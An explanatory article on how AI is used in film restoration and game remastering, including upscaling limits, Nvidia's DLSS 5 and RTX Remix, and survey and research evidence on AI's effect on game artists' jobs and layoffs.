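Restorers then fix dust, scratches, tears and flicker. A two-hour film has 172,800 frames, so a restorer who spent one minute on each would need 2,880 hours, or about 72 working weeks. Software saves most of that time. A speck of dust usually appears in only one frame, so the software looks for spots that are missing from the frames before and after, and uses those frames to fill them in. It can also delete a spark or a raindrop by mistake, because those appear just as briefly.

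Restoring colour takes more judgement. The dyes in old colour film fade at different rates, so many old prints have turned pink. A colourist rebalances each scene, guided by a well-kept print if one survives, or by the memory of someone who worked on the film. Restorers can disagree about the right result even with good sources. Filmmaker Magazine's *Seeing Eye to Eye* compares the colour styles of today's restoration laboratories.

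Finally, someone has to approve the result, ideally the director or cinematographer. Gregg Araki supervised the restoration of his film *Mysterious Skin*, according to Resillion. Francis Ford Coppola and his team restored 17 of his films between 2016 and 2024, and an expert interviewed by the film production magazine *Definition* (2024) cited this as a model of careful work. But directors also change their minds, so their approval doesn't guarantee that a film looks or plays as it originally did. Coppola, for example, re-edited *Apocalypse Now* for its 2019 release.

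### What AI does in a restoration

An association of European film archives has organized a workshop on AI for archivists and restorers. Il Cinema Ritrovato's *Association des Cinémathèques Européennes ACE Workshop* lists uses for "AI-assisted" tools, including removing dust and scratches, restoring colour, removing subtitles and enhancing the image. Archives also use AI to correct their catalogues and make them easier to search, which could help people find a better copy of a film.

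| Step | AI's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the best source | Helps to search catalogues | Inspect and compare the copies |
| Scanning | Little or none | Mend the film and run the scanner |
| Repairing damage | Does much of the routine cleaning | Check the result and fix difficult damage |
| Grading colour | Assists with faded colours | Decide how each scene should look |
| Approval | None | Compare the result with the evidence and accept or reject it |

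Bedoya (2026), head of restoration at the company Filmfinity, gave a conference talk on 8 October, three days after Kojima's podcast. He argued that the best approach combines machine learning with older image processing and "expert human supervision". One of his concerns was grain, the fine random texture that comes from the chemistry of film. An AI model can easily treat grain as noise and remove it, along with the texture of skin and cloth. Bedoya wants restorers to preserve grain as part of the picture.

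Restorers' claim that restoration needs them is credible, even though they have a professional interest in making it. The steps they want people to keep doing are mostly those where the film itself doesn't show what the result should be. An article in Museums and Heritage that is otherwise positive about AI includes colour grading, contrast and sound quality among the decisions that depend on understanding a film's context and aims.

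Kojima was partly right about film restoration, since AI already does much of the cleaning that people once did by hand. But if AI can't infer Kojima's reasons for his lighting, it is unlikely to infer those of a cinematographer who died decades ago. By his own argument, AI can't restore a film "easily" unless somebody who knows the film checks the work.

### Why enlargement invents detail

Sometimes the negative is lost and only a small or blurred copy survives. Restorers may then use AI to enlarge the copy, but many different sharp pictures could have produced the same blurred one.

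For example, a row of four pixels might cross an actor's cheek, each with a brightness from 0 to 100. A poor copy has half as many pixels, so each of its pixels is the average of two neighbouring pixels in the original.

| Sharp row | Blurred copy | What the sharp row shows |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0, 100 | 50, 50 | A dark line, such as a scar |
| 0, 100, 100, 0 | 50, 50 | A bright line, such as a wet streak |
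| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50 | Smooth skin |

Anyone who has only the blurred copy can't tell whether the actor had a scar. In a real picture, the number of possible originals grows quickly. Enlarging an HD film to 4K replaces each pixel with four. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, a pixel with a brightness of 128 could be replaced by any of about 11 million combinations of four pixels that average exactly 128.

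Developers train an enlargement model by shrinking sharp pictures and correcting the model's attempts to restore them. The model learns which sharp pictures are likely for a given blurred one. If the scar and the wet streak were equally likely, a model trained to keep its average error low would output the value halfway between them, 50 in every pixel, giving the actor smooth skin that matches neither possibility. A generative model instead produces one of the likely pictures, so the result looks sharp but may give him a scar he never had.

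More frames can distinguish between the scar, the wet streak and smooth skin. If the camera moves by one pixel, the next blurred frame will average the middle two pixels of the row. That average is 0 for the scar, 100 for the wet streak and 50 for smooth skin. A restorer working with a moving picture can therefore sometimes recover detail that is lost in a single photograph. DLSS upscaling benefits from earlier frames in the same way.

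*Plausibility is All You Need* (Andreose, Lis and Toniato, 2025) discusses using AI to fill in entire missing frames in early twentieth-century films, with examples from *The Rival Sculptor* (1911). The paper acknowledges that the model generates a believable link between the surviving frames and doesn't recover what was lost. It explores the view that a restoration is authentic if it gives the viewer a consistent experience, even where the images are new.

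That standard may suit an audience that wants to watch the film without a jump, but it is much less suitable for a historian studying how an actor moved, because the generated frames are evidence only of the model's predictions about how people move. An archive could serve both by keeping the scan with the gap and labelling the filled version. The ethics are still unsettled, and the Deutsche Kinemathek, a Berlin film archive, notes in its description of a session on AI that restorers have only recently developed formal guidelines for ethical restoration.

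### *True Lies*, *Grand Theft Auto* and *Greaser's Palace*

The best-known dispute over AI in film restoration concerns James Cameron's films, especially the 4K release of his 1994 action comedy *True Lies*. Park Road Post, Peter Jackson's post-production company in New Zealand, used machine learning to remove grain and sharpen the picture. Many viewers complained that the actors' skin looked waxy and the edges of objects unnaturally hard. Cameron had approved the new versions and dismissed the complaints.

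Robert Harris, who restored *Lawrence of Arabia*, agreed that *True Lies* now looked nothing like it had in cinemas, but thought the processing made it look far better than it otherwise might. The two sides were partly judging different things, since a picture can look good without being faithful to the original.

Cameron's case meets Kojima's condition that the creator should control the AI. As the director, Cameron had the right to make the change, but that didn't satisfy viewers who wanted the film they remembered.

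The leading example in games is *Grand Theft Auto: The Trilogy – The Definitive Edition* (2021), a remaster of three crime games from the early 2000s. The studio Grove Street Games used AI to enlarge many of the old textures, the flat images that cover a game's surfaces, and some shop signs came out misspelled. This is the same problem as with the scar, because a few blurred pixels can fit several letters, and a model that has learned what lettering looks like may still produce the wrong one. Players also mocked the characters' faces and the rain, but those problems had other causes.

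The publisher, Rockstar, approved the remaster for sale, but apologized within about a week and put the original PC versions back in its shop. In 2024, an update added a "Classic Lighting" setting that restored much of the originals' atmosphere. Players thought the lighting was wrong in a version released by the games' own publisher, so Kojima's worry about lighting applies to official releases as well as to strangers' mods.

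By contrast, Film Comment counted the restoration of Robert Downey Sr.'s surrealist western *Greaser's Palace* (1972) among the most important of its year. The work began after someone found the original negative in 2017. It reportedly took seven years, longer than planned, because the colour was hard to get right. Downey died in 2021, so other people must have made the final decisions.

These three cases don't allow a fair comparison between AI and people. The restorers of *Greaser's Palace* had an original negative and years to work on it, while Grove Street Games had a great many small textures from 20-year-old games. But the cases suggest that good sources and careful checking matter at least as much as the original director's approval.

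### Colouring pictures and cleaning up music

Colouring a black-and-white photograph involves more guesswork than enlarging one. A common formula for converting colour to grey adds 30% of the red value, 59% of the green and 11% of the blue. On a scale from 0 to 255, a red coat (200, 50, 98) and a green coat (40, 140, 50) both become a grey of about 100. AI can make the coat look natural in either colour, but only other evidence, such as the surviving coat or a letter describing it, can show which is right.

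Kojima was right that AI is good at this if the aim is a convincing picture. Someone without archival experience used AI to make *Beijing 100 Years Ago*, a video that adds music to old footage and colours the buildings, clothes and people in it. Viewers can enjoy it as a way of imagining the city, but its colours are poor evidence of what people wore.

Kojima's example is awkward for a director who wants his lighting left alone, because many film directors fought the colouring of black-and-white films in the 1980s. John Huston objected to a colour version of his crime film *The Asphalt Jungle* (1950), and after his death his children and the film's co-writer sued in France. In 1991 France's highest civil court ruled in their favour on the basis of the right of integrity. Huston had lit his film for black and white, and colouring it altered his choices in much the way Kojima fears AI will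 alter his own.

The comparison with music works better, at least for the Beatles' "Now and Then." John Lennon recorded the song on a home cassette in the late 1970s, with his piano partly drowning out his voice. For the Beatles' 2023 release, engineers used machine learning to separate the voice from the piano. The surviving members, Paul McCartney and Ringo Starr, finished the song with Lennon's voice. His widow, Yoko Ono, had given them the tape and supported the release.

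The software still had to estimate when it separated Lennon's voice from the piano, because many combinations of the two add up to the same recording. But both sounds were on the tape, and people who had known Lennon for years could judge whether the voice was right. Musicians also still had to make the record, and McCartney and Starr played new parts for it.

### What a remake changes besides the picture

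The idea that AI could end remakes is also harder to apply to games, because a remake usually changes how a game plays. For example, Konami and the Canadian studio Silicon Knights remade Kojima's 1998 game *Metal Gear Solid* as *Metal Gear Solid: The Twin Snakes* (2004), while Kojima was still at Konami.

The new version let players aim in first person, as in *Metal Gear Solid 2*. This made some fights much easier, because Kojima's team had designed the rooms for an overhead camera. The actors recorded their lines again, and the film director Ryuhei Kitamura directed new cutscenes. Kitamura has said that he kept close to the originals until Kojima asked him to use his own style. Kojima evidently didn't mind major changes to his work when he had picked the person and asked for the changes.

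*Metal Gear Solid Delta*, which Konami made with the studio Virtuos but without Kojima, follows the 2004 original more closely and reuses its voice recordings. But the developers rebuilt it in a modern game engine and added a closer camera and controls that let the hero walk while crouching.

If someone ran DLSS 5 on the 2004 original instead, it could improve the lighting on the hero's face and the look of the jungle leaves. It couldn't give him more detailed hands, smoother movements or the new controls, or make the game run on a console it wasn't written for. Modellers, animators, designers and programmers do that work. Other AI systems may take on some of it, but an image model such as DLSS 5 does only part of the work of lighting and texture artists.

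A remaster is easier to replace, because buyers are often paying mostly for a better picture. In *Takie wykorzystanie DLSS 5.0 mnie fascynuje. Czy właśnie zabijamy remastery?*, Łysoń (2026) asks whether DLSS 5 is killing remasters. He had been very critical of the technology in March, but he changed his mind about its use in old games after seeing it in a fan-made version of the 2001 role-playing game *Gothic* that runs on a modern engine.

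Łysoń found that the characters no longer looked like evenly lit blocks, and that wood, rock and clothing had more depth. The heavier shadows suited a game set in a grim prison colony. He was even more impressed by the early *Need for Speed* racing games, with their neon signs and wet roads, because players driving fast have little time to notice simple buildings and blurry textures.

*Gothic* kept its old models, world and animations, so he didn't consider it a remake, or at times even an ordinary remaster. He compared the effect to how people remember the game from more than 20 years ago. That describes its appeal well, but memory is an unreliable record of what the artists drew. The effect may be enough for someone who wants to replay an old game they already own, and that person might well skip a paid remaster. Since Kojima used "remake" loosely, his prediction is more plausible for paid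 remasters than for a game like *Delta*.

### DLSS 5 in RTX Remix

Nvidia already has a tool, RTX Remix, for people who want to remaster old games themselves. *Nvidia releases RTX Remix 1.5 with new RTX IO compression* (Nasir, 2026) explains that it intercepts the instructions a running game sends to the graphics chip and replaces the old shapes, materials and lights with new ones. NVIDIA's *Half-Life 2 RTX Playable Demo Out Now* describes this as improving the visuals while preserving the core gameplay. Because the rest of the game doesn't change, Remix by itself can't produce a remake like *The Twin Snakes*.

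AI was part of Remix before DLSS 5. Usmani's *Drop It Like It's Mod* describes tools that enlarge old textures eight times or more and add new detail in response to a written prompt. If the enlargement is eightfold in each direction, the model makes 64 pixels from each original pixel, so it has to invent nearly all of the fine detail. A modder can compare the result with the old texture and reject it, but many old textures were small when they were made, and a sharper original may not survive.

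HardverFokusz.hu reported on 25 October 2026 that Nvidia had released RTX Remix 1.6 with DLSS 5 (*Megérkezett az NVIDIA RTX Remix 1.6 és a DLSS 5*, 2026). Nvidia therefore added DLSS 5 in October, before Meikleham wrote about it on 3 November. The update also has experimental support for *Minecraft: Java Edition* and a method called sparse rendering that reduces computation. Nvidia demonstrated DLSS 5 with community projects including *Fallout 4 RTX*.

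*Portal with RTX* and the *Half-Life 2 RTX* demo also have DLSS 5, according to PlayGround.ru's *Portal with RTX и демоверсия Half-Life 2 RTX получили DLSS 5*. In Remix, modders can replace crude shapes and add ray tracing before DLSS 5 changes the picture, whereas a mod that only adds DLSS 5 leaves the old shapes and lighting unchanged.

*Half-Life 2 RTX* also suggests that remakes are not yet automatic. Orbifold Studios, a group of modders, has been updating the visuals of the 2004 shooter with Nvidia's support since at least 2023. It released a demo in March 2025, and more than a year and a half later the version that received DLSS 5 was still a demo. The modders have spent years on the visuals alone, even though they had Nvidia's AI tools and the story, level design and most of the code already existed.

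## What AI is doing to artists' jobs in games

On the podcast, Kojima said he disliked the idea of AI replacing the engineers and production teams who restore older works, and headline writers extended this worry to artists. Several kinds of artist build the scene that DLSS 5 alters, and AI has changed some of their jobs much more than others.

### AI in each art task

Concept artists draw characters and places before anyone builds them, usually making many rough versions for an art director to choose from. Image generators suit this stage because players never see most of the drawings. The artists and their director still pick what to keep. Blizzard trained an image generator, Blizzard Diffusion, on its own games to produce concept art, according to Bain's *How Will Generative AI Change the Video Game Industry?* The Japanese studio Level-5 said in 2023 that it used the image generator Stable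 Diffusion to make reference images for its artists, enlarge existing artwork and create parts of backgrounds, according to AUTOMATON's *Over 50% of Japanese game companies use AI in development*.

AI modelling tools can turn a drawing or a sentence into a 3D shape. The result may be good enough for a rock in the distance. A character is harder because its surface bends cleanly only if the polygons follow the elbows and mouth, and AI often puts polygons in the wrong places. A modeller has to check the shape and may have to rebuild it.

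AI can also make textures. Sandfall Interactive, a French studio, used AI-made textures as placeholders in *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* (2025), but its checks missed some, which stayed in the released game. The studio replaced them within days, but the Indie Game Awards later took back two prizes it had given the game.

AI mostly gives lighting artists faster previews. Many games calculate some of their lighting in advance, which is slow, so AI cleans up the grainy result of a quicker calculation. Artists can see sooner how moving a lamp would change the scene, but they still decide where to put it.

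Tools such as Epic's MetaHuman can turn a video of an actor into the movements of a digital face, which animators then correct against the video. Animators also use AI to clean up motion capture, for example when a character's feet slide along the ground. Electronic Arts' football games use a system that learned from recordings of real matches and creates some of the players' movements during play. Nobody can approve each of those movements in advance, so the animators can only test how the system usually behaves, and lighting artists have the same problem with DLSS 5.

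### What DLSS 5 itself could replace

DLSS 5 works on a finished picture, so artists still have to design, model and animate Sam's jacket. Studios that officially support DLSS 5 also have to tune the effect, as Kavic's team at Visual Concepts did for *NBA 2K27*.

A studio might still spend less on what DLSS 5 does well. An artist who would have spent two weeks making skin scatter light convincingly could stop after one and let the AI do the rest. The small extra lights that flatter a face in a cutscene might also seem unnecessary.

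This saving is hard to make for now because games still have to look good without DLSS 5. Most players can't use it, since it needs a recent Nvidia card and the PlayStation 5 and current Xbox have AMD chips, and those who can use it can turn it off. A studio that put less work into skin would be selling a worse-looking game to console players. The saving is more plausible for a PC-only remaster, or for future games if consoles get something similar.

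It is unknown whether DLSS 5 has created or removed any art jobs. In Nvidia's launch article, Kavic describes the tuning but not how many people did it or how long they took. By early December 2026, DLSS 5 had been out for only three months, and a large game takes years to make, so any effect on hiring would probably not be visible yet.

### How many people use AI, and for what

The Game Developers Conference (GDC) surveys people in the game industry about their work. It published two editions of its report in 2026, in January and November, because it moved publication from the start of the year to the end. *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that the November edition covers more than 2,600 people in 69 countries. About 63% of them live in the United States.

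In that edition, 40% of respondents said they used generative AI at work, up from 36%, according to GamesRadar+'s *More game devs are using gen AI compared to last year*. The most common use was research and brainstorming, at 73%. Only 8% used AI for final art or other finished assets. If that 8% is a share of the people who use AI, it is about 3% of everyone surveyed.

Other surveys produce much higher totals, mostly because they ask different people a different question.

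| Survey | Who answered | Any use of AI | Use in art |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDC, November 2026 | More than 2,600 game professionals | 40% | 8% for final art or assets |
| Vivrato, October 2026 | 101 studio leaders | 94% | 70% in Europe, 53% in North America |
| CESA, September 2026 | 1,349 developers in Japan | 85.8% | No separate figure |
| CESA, member companies | 53 companies in Japan | 26 companies | 12 companies, for visual assets |

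Vivrato, a consultancy, interviewed senior people about their whole studios, so a studio could count as using AI even if only one animator used an AI tool. It also counted older kinds of AI, such as software that predicts when players will quit. VGC's *Report finds that 94% of studios use AI* (2026) reports that 52% of those interviewed rated how deeply AI was built into their production at 3 out of 10 or lower.

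The Japanese figures come from CESA, the country's games industry association. *Over 85 Percent Of Japanese Game Developers Are Using AI* (Haddick, 2026) points out that the 85.8% figure includes people who use ChatGPT for office work, and that many of them may work for the same few companies. Of the developers, 837 thought AI expanded creativity, but only 147 thought it improved the game for players.

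Artists are among the people in the games industry least enthusiastic about generative AI. In the January edition of GDC's survey, 64% of visual and technical artists thought it was having a negative impact, compared with 52% of all respondents. The overall figure had been 18% in 2024, and by November it had reached 55%, with 8% saying the impact was positive.

Some of that change could come from who answered the survey. Beth Elderkin, the survey's project lead, explains in GamesBeat's *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs* that GDC redesigned the January edition to represent more of the industry. But a broader sample probably includes more people from publishing and marketing, who use AI far more than studio staff do, so it should have made the results more favorable to AI.

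Upper managers also use AI more than lower-level staff, at 47% compared with 29%, according to 80 Level's *Over 50% of game devs say generative AI harms industry*. An artist may therefore have little choice about using it. Wccftech's *AI is theft, I have to use it otherwise I'll get fired* takes its title from a respondent to the January survey, and in November a small group again said they had to use AI against their wishes.

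Several people told GDC in November that they feared losing skills by relying on AI. Beginners have the most to lose, because they learn the trade through dull jobs such as cleaning up motion capture and painting variations of a crate. Windows Central's *AI lowers the barrier to making games* raises the possibility that AI is shutting out the next generation of developers by taking over this work. A studio could look unaffected for years if it kept all its senior artists but stopped hiring anyone to succeed them.

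### Layoffs, and why AI is hard to blame

In the November survey, 34% of respondents had lost a job to layoffs in the previous two years, up from 28% in the edition before, according to the Taiwanese news site Yam News. Of those, 54% were still out of work, so about 18% of all respondents had lost a job in that period and not found another. The survey can't show how many lost their jobs because of AI.

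AI image generators became popular in 2022, just as the games industry began to struggle for other reasons. People had played and spent more during the pandemic, and companies had hired as if this would last. Spending then settled down and interest rates rose. Investors became more cautious, and publishers cancelled games already in development. Anyone who simply compared art jobs before and after 2022 would wrongly attribute the effects of this downturn to AI.

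The same problem affects research on other industries. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of the wider job market, notes that falls in jobs exposed to AI are hard to interpret if they partly reflect the state of the economy. California has lost about 114,000 creative jobs since late 2022, from a peak of 848,000, with film, television and sound losing 29.6% of their jobs. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) says AI did not cause the overall loss.

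Companies' explanations don't settle whether AI is causing layoffs. Auroch Digital, a British studio, blamed "market conditions" in October 2026 when it announced it would lay off about a quarter of its staff, according to Gematsu's *Auroch Digital to lay off 25 percent of staff* (2026). Ubisoft set up a generative AI subsidiary called Motherbrain in November, and Shanklin (2026) reported this and the company's latest layoffs in one headline, *Ubisoft lays off 166 more workers, opens a generative AI studio*. Ubisoft has lost 5,200 employees in four years. Kerr (2026), in *Ubisoft forms dedicated generative AI subsidiary Motherbrain*, leaves readers to decide whether the job losses and the subsidiary are related. Most of those jobs went before Motherbrain existed, but the latest cuts could still be connected to it.

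Krafton, the South Korean publisher of *PUBG*, came closer to naming AI as a reason. In autumn 2025 it declared itself an "AI-first" company, froze most hiring and offered staff money to resign. It was making large profits, so weak sales don't explain these decisions. But Krafton denied that it wanted to cut its workforce, the resignations were voluntary, and the offer was not specifically for artists.

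A games company's explanation for layoffs is weak evidence of whether AI replaced its artists. The company has reason to keep quiet about replacing artists with AI, because many players would be angry, but if it wants to impress investors, it has reason to blame AI rather than admit it hired too many people.

Companies that adopt AI don't always have smaller teams. Every company in a 2026 survey by the Japan Online Game Association used generative AI, yet the average staff running a smartphone game had reached 37 in 2025. Outlook Respawn's *Japan Online Game Survey Finds 100% GenAI Adoption* (2026) reports that this was 4.6 times the 2015 figure, which would have been about eight. Most of that growth probably came before the companies had useful AI tools, so it is better evidence of how large these games have become than of how AI will affect their teams.

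### Studies of demand for artists

Researchers can get around the bad timing by comparing artists who face more competition from AI with similar artists who face less. In an invented example, illustrators' output falls by 30% after an image generator appears, while comic artists' output falls by 10%. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the extra 20-percentage-point fall is the effect of the AI. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

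*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* compares illustrators with comic artists on Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art. After a popular image generator came out, AI-made pictures reached 22% of illustration posts but only 4% of comics. Illustrators who didn't mainly use AI began to post significantly less than comic artists, and their work attracted fewer bookmarks. The study attributes the difference to comics needing a character to look consistent across pictures, which AI did badly at the time.

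That is fairly strong evidence of an effect on illustrators, but posts on Pixiv aren't jobs, and many of the people posting there are amateurs. Game art is also more like a comic in that a character has to look the same from every side and in every scene. This may have protected game artists at first, but image generators have since become much better at keeping a character consistent, so the protection is probably weaker now.

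According to earlier research reviewed in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), image generators also significantly reduced freelance artists' work and earnings, and advertisements for image-creation jobs fell by 17%. This matters for games because studios buy a lot of art from outside and can stop commissioning a freelancer more easily than they can dismiss an employee.

Researchers disagree about whether skill protects people. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a study of design contests in which many lower-ranked designers left after AI entered, while the best ones kept working on complex briefs. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest and may have done worst. Both findings could be right, since a complicated design leaves room for skill, whereas a client who only wants a decent picture may no longer see why they should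 pay more for an expert. *AI and jobs* also warns that data from freelance sites cover short periods and may not represent other workers.

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) found a similar mix of benefit and harm in interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Of the 11 in design and media, ten used AI and seven said it was replacing work. One designer who used AI said it could make a logo in 15 minutes at most, compared with the three to five days it used to take, and that many people were losing their jobs because of AI.

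U.S. national statistics look much less alarming. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026) compares artistic occupations with high and low exposure to AI, using official wage and employment data from 2017 to 2024. Earnings changed similarly in both groups. Some highly exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023, but Gallup, where Makridis also works, calls the differences modest.

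*Creative work in the age of generative AI* is the best evidence against the idea that AI has already devastated artists' jobs, because it covers employees as well as freelancers. But its data end in 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Makridis also measured exposure by how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with. The main threat to illustrators is image generators, so this measure could rank a copywriter as more exposed than a concept artist.

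Artists report more harm than the statistics show. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 verified professional artists for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. Most of them strongly opposed using generative AI, and they overwhelmingly described its effects on their workplaces as negative, including more stress and fewer opportunities. Some felt pressured by bosses, clients or colleagues to use it. People who are angry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey, and artists who lose a commission often can't know why. But artists can notice changes that employment figures don't measure, such as a job that now consists of correcting AI-generated images.

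### What studios, unions and executives want

Some companies refuse AI-made art. Tim Bender, who runs the strategy-game publisher Hooded Horse, forbids it in his contracts with developers. He also discourages AI placeholders, since developers can forget to replace one before release, as happened at Sandfall. GamesRadar+'s *It creates lesser games* draws on conversations with 25 independent developers who avoid generative AI, even though small studios might seem to have the most to gain from cheap art.

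Swen Vincke, head of Larian, the Belgian studio behind *Baldur's Gate 3*, said in December 2025 that staff used generative AI to explore ideas, including early in concept art, but that none of the output would appear in the next game. He said Larian employed 72 artists, 23 of them concept artists, and was hiring more. Many players and artists were still furious. A few weeks later, he announced that Larian would stop using AI for concept art so that nobody could doubt where its designs came from. He had also said that AI hadn't made the studio much more efficient, so Larian probably lost little by the change.

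Unions have concentrated on consent, pay and advance warning. The American performers' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike against major games companies for almost a year, and in 2025 won a contract that requires a performer's consent, and payment, for an AI replica. Visual artists have no equally strong precedent. Employed artists usually don't own the pictures they draw, so Blizzard could train an image generator on its artists' work without asking them. Contract terms about AI's effect on jobs may be more useful to these artists. In 2023, game testers at Microsoft's ZeniMax won a term requiring the company to notify their union if AI could affect their work, and to negotiate if the union asks.

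Executives tend to expect more work from the same people. Strauss Zelnick, who runs Take-Two, the owner of *NBA 2K27*'s publisher, has argued that AI will make staff more productive and lead to more jobs. Jobs could grow if cheaper art let studios make more or larger games and enough people bought them. The prediction is less convincing when the industry has been cancelling games for lack of money.

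Shinji Mikami, who created *Resident Evil*, wishes generative AI would vanish and fears that developers will lose their jobs to it, according to a GamesRadar+ headline. Kojima's position is closer to Zelnick's, at least for his own studio, since he said in October that AI helps his team meet deadlines sooner. He didn't say whether the studio would use the time saved to start another game or would manage with fewer people.
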